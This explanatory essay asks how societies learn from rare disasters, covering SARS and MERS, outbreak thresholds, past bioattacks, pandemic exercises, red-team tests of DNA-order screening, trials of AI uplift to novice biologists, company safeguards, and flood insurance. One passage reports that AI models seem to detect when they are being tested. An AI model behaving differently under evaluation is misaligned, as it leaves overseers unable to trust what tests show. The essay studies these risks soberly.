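Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002 and killed 774 of the roughly 8,100 people known to have caught it. Health workers ended the outbreak by July 2003, mainly by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. Doctors first identified Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in Saudi Arabia in 2012. Coronaviruses cause SARS, MERS and COVID-19. SARS and MERS spread less easily than COVID-19 but killed a larger share of patients, according to *Factors Influencing Asia-Pacific Countries' Success Level in Curbing COVID-19*.

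One traveller brought MERS to South Korea in May 2015, and the outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. MERS was not then on the country's list of legally designated infectious diseases. *Infectious disease-related laws* recounts that government auditors later found officials had been slow to investigate and then stopped too early. No company had an approved test, so private laboratories had to work out which research products they could safely use. Forty hospitals began testing only on 6 June, around when new cases started to fall.

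South Korea had also responded poorly to SARS and to the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19*, so those outbreaks had not prepared it well enough for MERS. After MERS, new legislation put epidemiological investigators in the health ministry and 16 local governments, and an emergency operations centre began monitoring outbreaks day and night. Officials gained the power to authorise unlicensed tests in an emergency and set up a standing group to work with private experts.

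Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, describe how the country's testing system improved with practice. The disease control agency needed about 60 days to get tests authorised and private laboratories ready during the Zika emergency of 2016, but only ten for COVID-19. It invited manufacturers to submit tests on 28 January 2020, when it knew of only four patients, and the first authorisation came a week later. On 7 February, 47 medical institutions started testing, which raised national capacity from 2,000 people a day to 20,000. When the agency needed to test about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu later that month, it had enough laboratories to do so. Park and colleagues work for the agency, so they have an interest in presenting its response as a success, but the dates are easy to check.

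SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan and led the authorities to seal off a Taipei hospital with patients and staff inside. Afterwards, Taiwan set up a national command centre for epidemics, and on 31 December 2019 it began inspecting passengers arriving from Wuhan. By the end of 2020 it had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in a population of almost 24 million. South Korea had recorded about 900, or 18 per million, while Britain and the United States had each recorded more than 1,000 per million.

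Cross-country studies find a similar pattern. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* finds that countries with experience of SARS did better, even after adjusting for other factors. *Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality* reports that mortality in 2020 was 114 times as high in Western countries as in the East, and links earlier SARS cases with fewer deaths. Neither a country's score on a health security index nor its supply of doctors and hospital beds seemed to protect it.

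Much of that difference must have other causes. People in the West were older and more often obese, which makes COVID-19 more dangerous. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* points out that many Koreans already wore masks against air pollution and seasonal dust. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control arrivals more easily than most countries. Japan had much less experience of SARS and MERS but still recorded fewer than 30 deaths per million in 2020. Australia, which had hardly any SARS cases, recorded about 35. *Why were some countries more successful than others* mentions the United States as a counterexample, since it had dealt with a few cases of both diseases and still did badly. Experience almost certainly helped South Korea to test sooner, but these comparisons can't show how many lives it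 saved.

A comparison of one policy in two countries is more informative. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, notes that before COVID-19 only the United States and South Korea had laws for authorising unlicensed medical products in an emergency. Both authorised their first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. South Korea then tested on a huge scale while the United States fell behind. Later, the United States authorised vaccines quickly while South Korea was slow.

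Kim traces this difference to the crises that produced the laws. The American law followed the anthrax letters of 2001 and was meant mainly to get vaccines and drugs to people after an attack. The Korean law followed MERS, when the country had struggled most with finding cases. Other things mattered too. For example, American companies developed some of the leading vaccines, and a country with few infections could wait at less risk. But if Kim is even partly right, a small crisis prepares a country for the parts of a large one that resemble it, and much less for the rest.

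Some lessons from SARS did not apply to COVID-19. SARS patients spread the disease mostly when they were visibly ill, so isolating people with a fever worked well. People with COVID-19 could infect others before they felt ill, or without ever feeling ill. Several Asia-Pacific countries had added scanners at their borders to detect travellers with a fever, but the scanners missed many who carried the virus.

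China had suffered more from SARS than any other country. According to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*, China took about three months to impose state-level controls during SARS, but imposed much larger ones within two months of the first COVID-19 cases. McCloskey and Heymann (2020), in *SARS to novel coronavirus*, concluded early in the outbreak that China had applied many of the lessons of SARS and responded better as a result. The virus nevertheless spread worldwide and killed millions of people, so a response improved by learning from a small outbreak can still fail to contain a large one.

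### The outbreak threshold

Whether an infection stays small depends heavily on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each patient infects. Suppose R is 0.5. One case leads on average to half a case, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Counting the first patient, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This comes to two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. The outbreak may be terrible for those infected, but it dies out without any new defence. When R is above 1, each round of infections is on average larger than the one before, and the outbreak can keep growing until there are too few people left to infect.

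The table shows the results of a simple model for a country of 50 million people, roughly the population of South Korea. The model assumes that nobody is immune at the start, that people mix at random and that they don't change their behaviour as the disease spreads.

| Reproduction number | Chance that one case starts a large epidemic | Total cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | None | 2 on average |
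| 0.9 | None | 10 on average |
| 1.1 | 18% | 8.8 million if it takes off |
| 1.5 | 58% | 29 million if it takes off |
| 2 | 80% | 40 million if it takes off |

Real epidemics are more complicated, because frightened people stay at home and governments intervene. But a modest change in how easily a pathogen spreads can still make the difference between a cluster of ten patients and an epidemic of millions.

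Fraud has no such threshold. If criminals attempt twice as many scams and the same share succeed, losses double. A check that stops half of 100 scams should stop about half of 100,000, at least until the criminals adapt, because one customer's loss doesn't usually cause another's. (Computer worms such as WannaCry are an exception, because they spread like infections.)

The same defence can have very different effects on either side of the threshold. Suppose a measure cuts transmission by 20 percent. Against a disease with an R of 0.9, it reduces the average outbreak from ten cases to fewer than four. Against one with an R of 1.2, it lowers R to 0.96 and prevents an epidemic that could have infected 31 percent of the population. If R is 3, the measure lowers it only to 2.4, and the share of people infected falls from 94 percent to 88 percent.

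A ministry can still learn something from the small outbreak if it measures the effect on transmission instead of the number of cases prevented. It can then work out what a 20 percent cut in transmission would do at a higher R. But the estimate holds only if the new disease spreads in a similar way and the ministry can keep up the measure in a larger outbreak. A team that can trace the contacts of 100 patients a day, for example, couldn't keep up with 10,000 new patients a day.

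SARS was a better test in this respect than MERS. Each SARS patient infected two or three others on average before controls began, so health workers had to push R below 1, and they did. MERS has generally had an R below 1 outside hospitals. The Korean outbreak was unusually large for a single imported case, and a few superspreaders caused 83 percent of the transmission. If every imported case led to 186 infections on average, R would be about 0.995. Most travellers with MERS have infected few people or none, so the average outbreak is far smaller.

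Chance also makes it hard to tell from small outbreaks whether R is above the threshold of 1. At an R of 1.1, about 82 percent of outbreaks that begin with one case die out on their own. Officials who know only that an outbreak died out therefore have little evidence that R is below 1, because that outcome is just 1.2 times as likely at an R of 0.9 as at 1.1. Ten such outbreaks in a row would be only about seven times as likely. If R is 1.1, the eleventh outbreak could infect millions even though the pathogen is no more contagious than before.

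### The record of biological attacks

A ministry can learn about testing and isolation from natural outbreaks, but they provide no experience of stopping an attacker. Officials have very few attacks to learn from. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, compared with a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks. Three episodes have had the most influence.

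In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon, hoping to keep voters away from a county election. They made 751 people ill with salmonella, though nobody died. Health investigators identified the bacterium but suspected careless food handling. They learned that the contamination was deliberate about a year later, after Rajneesh accused some of his followers. Two followers went to prison. The attack changed public health policy very little, and investigators waited until 1997 to publish a full account, partly because they feared imitators.

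The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological agents, and failed. When it released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about a smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill and officials did not realise what had happened. The cult also made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Japan then banned private possession of sarin, and the US Congress funded training for emergency workers in large American cities. The subway attack was a useful lesson in treating people who collapse together at a known place, but patients with an infectious disease might turn up days after exposure at clinics all over the country.

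In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney suggested a link with al-Qaeda, which had carried out the attacks of 11 September. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory, who killed himself before he could stand trial. A later review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

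By then the United States had reorganised its biodefences with terrorism in mind. It bought vaccines and drugs for a national stockpile, passed its emergency authorisation law and installed BioWatch, a network of air sensors in major cities. Harmless natural microbes often set off these sensors, and the false alarms undermined trust in the system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

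None of these attacks tested defences against a spreading pathogen. Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, salmonella in The Dalles mainly affected people who had eaten the contaminated food, and sarin isn't infectious. The harm depended on how many people the attackers reached directly, as it does in fraud. In the outbreak model, R was close to zero, so a ministry could learn little about quarantines, mass testing or rapidly made vaccines from even a perfect account of all three attacks.

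### Why attacks have been rare

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. She asked biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience why so few people have used pathogens when they can do so much harm. They told her that biological weapons are hard to make and also bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and can't vaccinate his own side without giving the plan away. Bombs, guns, chemicals and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

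An AI system that explains laboratory work could add considerably to the danger of biological attacks if would-be attackers fail mainly because they lack skill, but it might add little if the people with the skill don't want to attack anyone. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet attacks have remained extremely rare, which suggests that motive matters. But Batalis points out that there have been too few attacks to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier.

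Experts also disagree about how many people have the skill. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, while the other narrowed the number to between 40 and 70. A long record without attacks is good evidence of restraint if thousands of people could have carried one out, but if only a few dozen could have, it may reflect little more than their small number.

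Olvera adds that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so it may not change which weapon an attacker prefers. This argument is persuasive for attackers who want to defeat an enemy or win an election, but less persuasive for a group that wants to kill indiscriminately. Aum's leader preached that the world was about to end, and the cult kept returning to biological weapons after they had failed. Olvera accepts that this could change, for example if automated laboratories reduced the skill required or economic upheaval left more people with a grievance.

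### Whether weaker attackers will fail first

Failed biological attacks may still give warning of a more serious one. Most people who might try such an attack are not experts, so early attempts should mostly fail. Police and health officials could study these failures and strengthen their defences before a more capable attacker appeared.

Whether small attacks and outbreaks prepare people for large ones depends on how many attempts fail and how many of the failures anyone notices. Suppose one attempt in 20 succeeds and the authorities notice half of the failures. There will be 19 failures on average before the first success, and the chance that it comes with no warning is about 10 percent. If the authorities notice only one failure in ten, the chance rises to 34 percent. Now suppose they again notice half of the failures, but better AI tools allow one attempt in four to succeed. There will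 be only three failures on average before the first success, and the chance of no warning is 40 percent.

The history suggests that people notice far fewer failures than the hopeful version assumes. Nobody recognised Aum's release of anthrax for what it was, and people mistook even the successful attack in Oregon for an accident for about a year. The anthrax letters also fit the theory badly because, if the FBI was right, the only fatal attack came from an expert with access to one of the best laboratories in the country, not from an amateur who had improved on earlier failures.

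AI could also help weak and strong attackers at the same time. When a new model or a way around its safeguards spreads within weeks, the first clumsy attempts and the first competent one might come close together, leaving officials little of Toner's adaptation buffer. But Olvera's practitioners expect physical laboratory work to remain difficult no matter what AI can explain. If they are right, amateurs will keep failing for longer and the authorities will have more chances to catch them.

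A ministry can learn only part of what it needs from a failed biological attack, even one that everyone notices. The failure helps most with what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. For example, police may learn how the attackers recruited people and bought supplies. But an attack usually fails before the pathogen has spread, so it provides almost no evidence about whether tests, masks or vaccines would contain an outbreak.

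## Exercises, tests and trials in place of real events

If a health ministry can't learn from a failed attack whether its tests, masks or vaccines would work, it can try to produce evidence in other ways. It can hold an exercise, in which officials practise their decisions during an imagined outbreak. It can arrange an adversarial test, in which friendly attackers try to get past a particular defence, such as the checks companies run on DNA orders. Or it can pay for a capability trial, which measures what an attacker could do, for example by giving volunteers an AI system and a laboratory and recording how far they get.

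Governments can learn from exercises, tests and trials without anyone dying, and can repeat them as often as they can afford to. But each method shows only part of what a real event would. An exercise can reveal that two agencies both think they are in charge, but not how fast a virus would spread, because the organisers decide that in advance. An adversarial test can expose a hole in a defence, but it doesn't show whether attackers would look for it. A capability trial can show that people are able to do something dangerous, but not how many would want to.

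### Two rehearsals for influenza

British officials began planning a large pandemic exercise, Cygnus, in 2014, but postponed it to deal with a real epidemic, Ebola (Public Health England, 2023). It took place over three days in October 2016. About 950 people from central and local government, the health service and prisons imagined a worst-case influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused up to 400,000 excess deaths (Pegg, 2020, *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?*). Public Health England concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The Covid inquiry later heard that the government had withheld the lessons from local government, although councils would have to carry out much of any response (Peters, *Lloyd*).

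The Department of Health and Human Services ran the American exercise, Crimson Contagion, in stages between January and August 2019, ending only months before COVID-19 appeared. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and it made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. According to the draft report, which the New York Times published in March 2020, federal officials were unsure which agency was in charge, states did not know how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough masks, syringes or drugs for itself. All these problems recurred during the real pandemic.

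Governments did act on some of these findings. After Cygnus, British officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which gave ministers a text they could quickly adapt for COVID-19, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020). The Department of Health and Social Care says the government accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. But the Covid inquiry found that preparing for Brexit had taken priority over carrying them out, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. Cygnus had also exposed shortages of protective equipment and critical care beds, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*, and hospitals ran short of protective equipment in 2020. In the United States, White House officials pointed to a September 2019 order on improving flu vaccines, which was of little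 use against a coronavirus.

Both exercises concerned influenza, which limited what anyone could learn from them. Officials planning for flu can expect to have a working test and some useful drugs, and they know roughly how to make a vaccine. They may also assume that the virus will spread too fast to contain. According to the ministerial statement, the organisers of Cygnus did not design it to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. British participants therefore had no reason to discover that the country couldn't test and trace on a large scale. The inquiry later criticised planners for paying too little attention to the systems needed for this, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024). In the United States, Crimson Contagion had not prepared officials for the faulty test kits that the government first sent to state laboratories.

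In February 2016 British officials held a smaller exercise, Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, a better way to collect data on patients' contacts, and arrangements for taking samples in the community. All three would have been useful in 2020. The scenario chosen for the main exercise mattered partly because ministers and hundreds of officials attended that one.

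Exercises are probably better at exposing confusion than at predicting what leaders will decide. If two departments each expect the other to buy masks, an exercise will reveal the mistake even though the virus is imaginary. But a minister who closes schools in an exercise doesn't have to face parents who have lost their jobs, so the decision is weak evidence of what they would do in a real crisis.

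The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Governments would publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Outsiders could then point out what the organisers had not thought to include, though publication might also make officials less frank.

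### Scoring countries before the event

In October 2019, two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of COVID-19, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how well they could deal with an outbreak. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American security organisation), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced the index. They scored each country out of 100 on questions about its laboratories, laws, plans, hospitals and political risks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th.

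The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to compare a measure of preparedness with a real catastrophe. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the Global Health Security Index did not predict how well rich countries responded in the first months. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no clear link between several preparedness scores, including this index, and rates of infection or death. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and each other.

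These comparisons may have been biased against the index. A country with few laboratories will miss many of its COVID-19 deaths and so appear to have done well, while rich countries, which tend to score highly, have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both by using estimated excess deaths and adjusting for age, and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Some of these researchers had worked on the index or for the organisations behind it, but the adjustments are reasonable.

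Even if Ledesma and colleagues are right about the average, the index gave little warning that the two highest-scoring countries would do so badly. It mostly measured what countries had, such as laboratories and written plans, and could not measure how their leaders would use them. The United States scored poorly on access to healthcare and public confidence in government, but its overall score hid these weaknesses, so a ministry could learn more from its low marks than from its rank.

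### An exercise about AI and biology

NTI also runs exercises about fictional pandemics. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes one that NTI held at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior people from government, industry and research took part. In the scenario, an extremist group posed as a biotechnology company and used AI design tools to engineer a virus. The participants first heard of about 55,000 cases in 13 countries. By the end of the scenario, a little over a year later, there had been 857 million cases and 60 million deaths.

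Participants judged the scenario plausible, and none of them favoured waiting to see what happened. They then compared ways of preventing the misuse of biological design tools. They thought managed access was the most promising. Under this approach, developers check who users are before giving them the most powerful tools. Participants liked the idea of tools that screen their own outputs, but doubted that the technology was ready. They were least enthusiastic about controls on the data used to train the tools, because so much of it is already public.

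The exercise is useful evidence about which policies experienced people might support, but it provides little evidence about the chance of such an attack, because the organisers had already decided that the extremists would succeed. Some participants argued that the need for materials, equipment and hands-on skill would still stop many attackers, and the exercise could not show whether they were right. The organisers also chose the participants, and there were only 14. Two of them worked for a company that sells synthetic DNA, which gave them useful expertise but also an interest in how governments regulate it.

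The death toll depended just as heavily on the organisers' choices. Severance and colleagues explain that the modellers gave the virus a reproduction number of 2.4 and assumed that distancing and masks would cut transmission by 40 percent, roughly as they had estimated for COVID-19. That cut lowers the reproduction number to 1.44. A 60 percent cut would have lowered it to 0.96, and the outbreak would have faded out. The modellers also assumed that one infection in ten would cause severe paralysis. If it had been one in a hundred, the same number of infections would have killed fewer than nine million people.

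The exercise was meant to start a discussion about prevention, so none of this makes it a bad one. But people who remember the figure of 60 million may mistake it for a finding.

### Attacking a defence on purpose

In an adversarial test, the organisers don't decide the outcome. Security companies have long tested computer networks this way, by hiring people to break in and report how they did it. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a similar test of the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders (Wittmann and colleagues, in *Science*). The team found a weakness that would have let some of these orders through. They told suppliers and officials privately, and the makers of the software largely repaired it before the team published. The repaired software still missed about 3 percent of the test cases that worried the team most.

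The team worked on computers and made nothing dangerous, yet they completed the whole feedback loop, including a second test of how well the repair worked. They also borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security, but left the most sensitive material out of the paper and shared it only with researchers who passed a check.

Suppliers improved a defence against engineered pandemics without any attack taking place, and they have measurements of the improvement. This is the best available reply to the claim that people can learn how to prevent a catastrophe only by going through one.

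A company learns more from failing an adversarial test than from passing one. If testers get a dangerous DNA order through, the company knows its screening has a hole. If they submit 300 disguised orders and the company catches them all, the rule of three puts the share it misses below 1 percent, but only for orders like those in the test. A real attacker might try something the testers never thought of. The attacker might also buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders, which better software at other suppliers would not prevent. Transformer noted in February 2026 that no American law required screening. The government has since introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to an article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

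### Measuring what novices can do

People disagree about how much AI would help an untrained attacker. By 2025, AI systems were outscoring expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but answering questions is not the same as doing the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, the method doctors use to test drugs, of whether AI helps novices do that work.

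For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease. The participants came from around Boston, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI systems of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

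Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The rates are similar, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed an effect. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

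Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Its result, four successes against five, is about 2.4 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should still give doubling a chance of about 30 percent.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less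 weight than the main result, but it makes a very large benefit from these models unlikely.

Novices gained much more from AI when they worked only on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, but the contrast with the laboratory trial is plausible, because both groups in that trial said the most helpful resource was YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work.

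The laboratory trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, so participants did not have to obtain anything illegally or hide from the police. Those tasks would make a real attack harder than the trial. But the participants had no particular wish to make a virus and stopped after eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might continue for years or hire somebody with training. Nobody knows which of these differences has the larger effect.

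### What the trial changed

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, and the others were experts in biosecurity or virology. The table gives the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

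| Group | With the internet only | With AI as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the worst predictions, though there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The trial corrected a belief that specialists had formed from their own experience, without an attack taking place.

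The trial's results had much less effect on estimates of the danger. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Thirty didn't change their answer, and nine raised it. They may have been right to move so little, since the skill of novices is only one of many things affecting the risk. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters put the risk at 0.7 percent.

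Forecasters soon learned how wrong they had been about the trial, but if 2028 passed without a catastrophe, they could not tell from that whether 0.3 percent had been a better estimate of the risk than 0.03 percent or 1 percent.

### Results that go out of date

The trial measured AI systems that companies have since replaced. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, according to a co-author's reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Companies released four new leading models while it was running. Research often lags behind new models in this way. At a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists, a participant noted that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and had tested models from 2022.

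Newer models might have changed the result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI systems. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials in one task. Many of them had also asked for wrong materials, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41 percent of those 29 and nearly twice the rate implied by the original records. Lack of hands-on skill therefore explains fewer of the failures than it first appeared to.

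The AI systems had often given bad advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they infer that a new trial could show a larger benefit. A larger benefit is likely, but only a new trial can measure it, because people who get past one mistake may fail at the next step.

A writer at METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of every new model. This would work best for models that a company keeps on its own computers, because the company could strengthen the safeguards if a trial found a problem. A company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download, so the trial would have to come before the release. Otherwise, people would learn of the danger too late to do anything about it.

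Repeating the tests won't help if models behave differently in them than in real use. Transformer reports that models increasingly seem to detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to tell what they can really do. This problem is unusual in safety testing, because equipment such as a pump can't detect an inspection.

### Safeguards without an attack

Companies have already strengthened safeguards based on tests alone. In one of Anthropic's tests, people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its normal protections scored higher and made fewer important mistakes than those who had only the internet, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). An earlier experiment in 2024 had found no evidence that Claude helped people carry out basic laboratory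 procedures. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, including automatic systems that check requests and answers and can block dangerous ones.

OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

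Both companies acted before any attack and without proof that one had become easier. Anthropic acted because it could no longer confidently rule out that its model would help people who have a basic scientific education carry out an attack. This is a much lower standard of evidence than a bank needs to show that a new warning reduces fraud, but it can be enough to justify restricting a capability.

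The laboratory trial came later and included Opus 4. If Anthropic had waited for its results, it might have concluded that the protections were unnecessary, but the trial was too small to justify that conclusion. Starting early also had a practical advantage because safeguards can take months to build, and a METR author argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows an urgent need. Earlier use also lets companies find out how often the safeguards block legitimate scientists, which they can measure without an attack.

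The benefit of blocking dangerous requests is much harder to measure. Anthropic says that in 2026 it stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. The company can count the requests it blocked and check whether its filters classified the subject correctly, but it usually can't find out whether a scientist meant harm or would have succeeded if the model had answered.

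## Whether warnings lead to lasting change

Officials can learn what to fix from a near miss, a small outbreak or a laboratory trial, but this protects people only if they make the fix and maintain it. This is easier when the harm is frequent. A bank that dropped a good check on payments would probably see its losses rise within weeks, but a health ministry that let its stock of masks expire might not find out for decades how much harm the mistake did.

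### Forgetting floods

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) used flood insurance to measure how long Americans keep responding to a disaster. Ordinary home insurance in the United States doesn't cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for people whose homes have flooded. So if more people buy insurance after a flood, the most likely reason is that they have become more worried about the next one.

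The data cover about 27 million one-year flood insurance policies over 18 years, and 643 floods that led the president to declare a disaster. Gallagher controlled for geography and trends over time, and assumed that which communities flooded in a given year was otherwise random. The number of policies per person rose by as much as 9 percent after a flood, then fell steadily until, after nine years, he could no longer detect any effect. When another flood hit the same community, the rise and fall repeated.

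The rise is as puzzling as the fall, because most communities have decades of flood records and one more flood adds little to them. If a town has flooded five times in 50 years, another flood the next year raises the yearly frequency from 10 percent to just under 12 percent. But a family that has lived there for ten years, has seen one flood, and relies only on its own experience would raise its estimate from 10 percent to 18 percent. After nine more years without a flood, its estimate would be back at 10 percent.

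Gallagher found that homeowners bought flood insurance more like people who knew of only some past floods than like people who knew the whole record. When he simulated buyers who took into account every major flood since 1958, their purchases did not rise and fall as real sales did. Homeowners may forget old floods, or newcomers may never have heard of them. Sales fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers explain part of the decline, but he couldn't see which homeowners had dropped their policies.

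Television news of a flood also led people to buy more insurance. In communities that had not flooded but received the same local stations as one that had, the increase was about a third as large as in the flooded community. It was just as large when the two communities had very different flood histories, so people seem to have reacted to the news without considering how relevant it was to them.

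Letting a flood insurance policy lapse isn't always a mistake, since most homeowners pay 30 to 40 percent more than their expected damage would justify. People also don't always forget so quickly. In *Learning from experience*, Petkov and Ortega (2025) found that after one large flood, the increase in insurance disappeared within three years in the official flood zone but lasted just outside it. This may be because people inside the zone already knew they were at risk, while those outside learned it from the flood.

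Forgetting matters more when disasters are rare. Suppose a country prepares after a pandemic, and the preparations disappear within nine years, as the extra flood insurance did. If the chance of another pandemic is 2 percent a year, there is about an 83 percent chance that the next one will come after the preparations have gone.

### What voters reward

Elected governments have another reason to neglect preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. It examined changes within each county, so that lasting differences between counties would not bias the results, and controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given election.

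Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party did better in counties that had received more disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, and they estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. Over roughly the same period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

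Voters were apparently ignoring the value of preparedness spending. Each dollar reduced damage by an estimated $7.37 within one four-year election cycle and by about $15 over the life of the investment, assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent depreciation a year. Both estimates are uncertain. The standard error of the first implies a range from about $1.60 to $13, and if officials had already paid for the most urgent projects, the next dollar would save less. But even at $1.60 per dollar, the spending would have saved more than it cost.

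Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. This suggests the problem is not just that one president pays for a flood barrier and a successor gets the credit. They also found that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, and not when it paid for shared purposes such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for pandemic preparedness, which consists almost entirely of shared goods like laboratories and stockpiles.

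Governments may also respond to one disaster by preparing less for others. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal grants to fire departments, mostly connected with terrorism, rose sharply. Other spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. Sixty-nine percent said the government should put prevention first, while 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Support for prevention fell somewhat after people read arguments for relief, but support for relief fell about as much after they read arguments for prevention.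 Respondents also favoured imaginary governors who had spent more on prevention.

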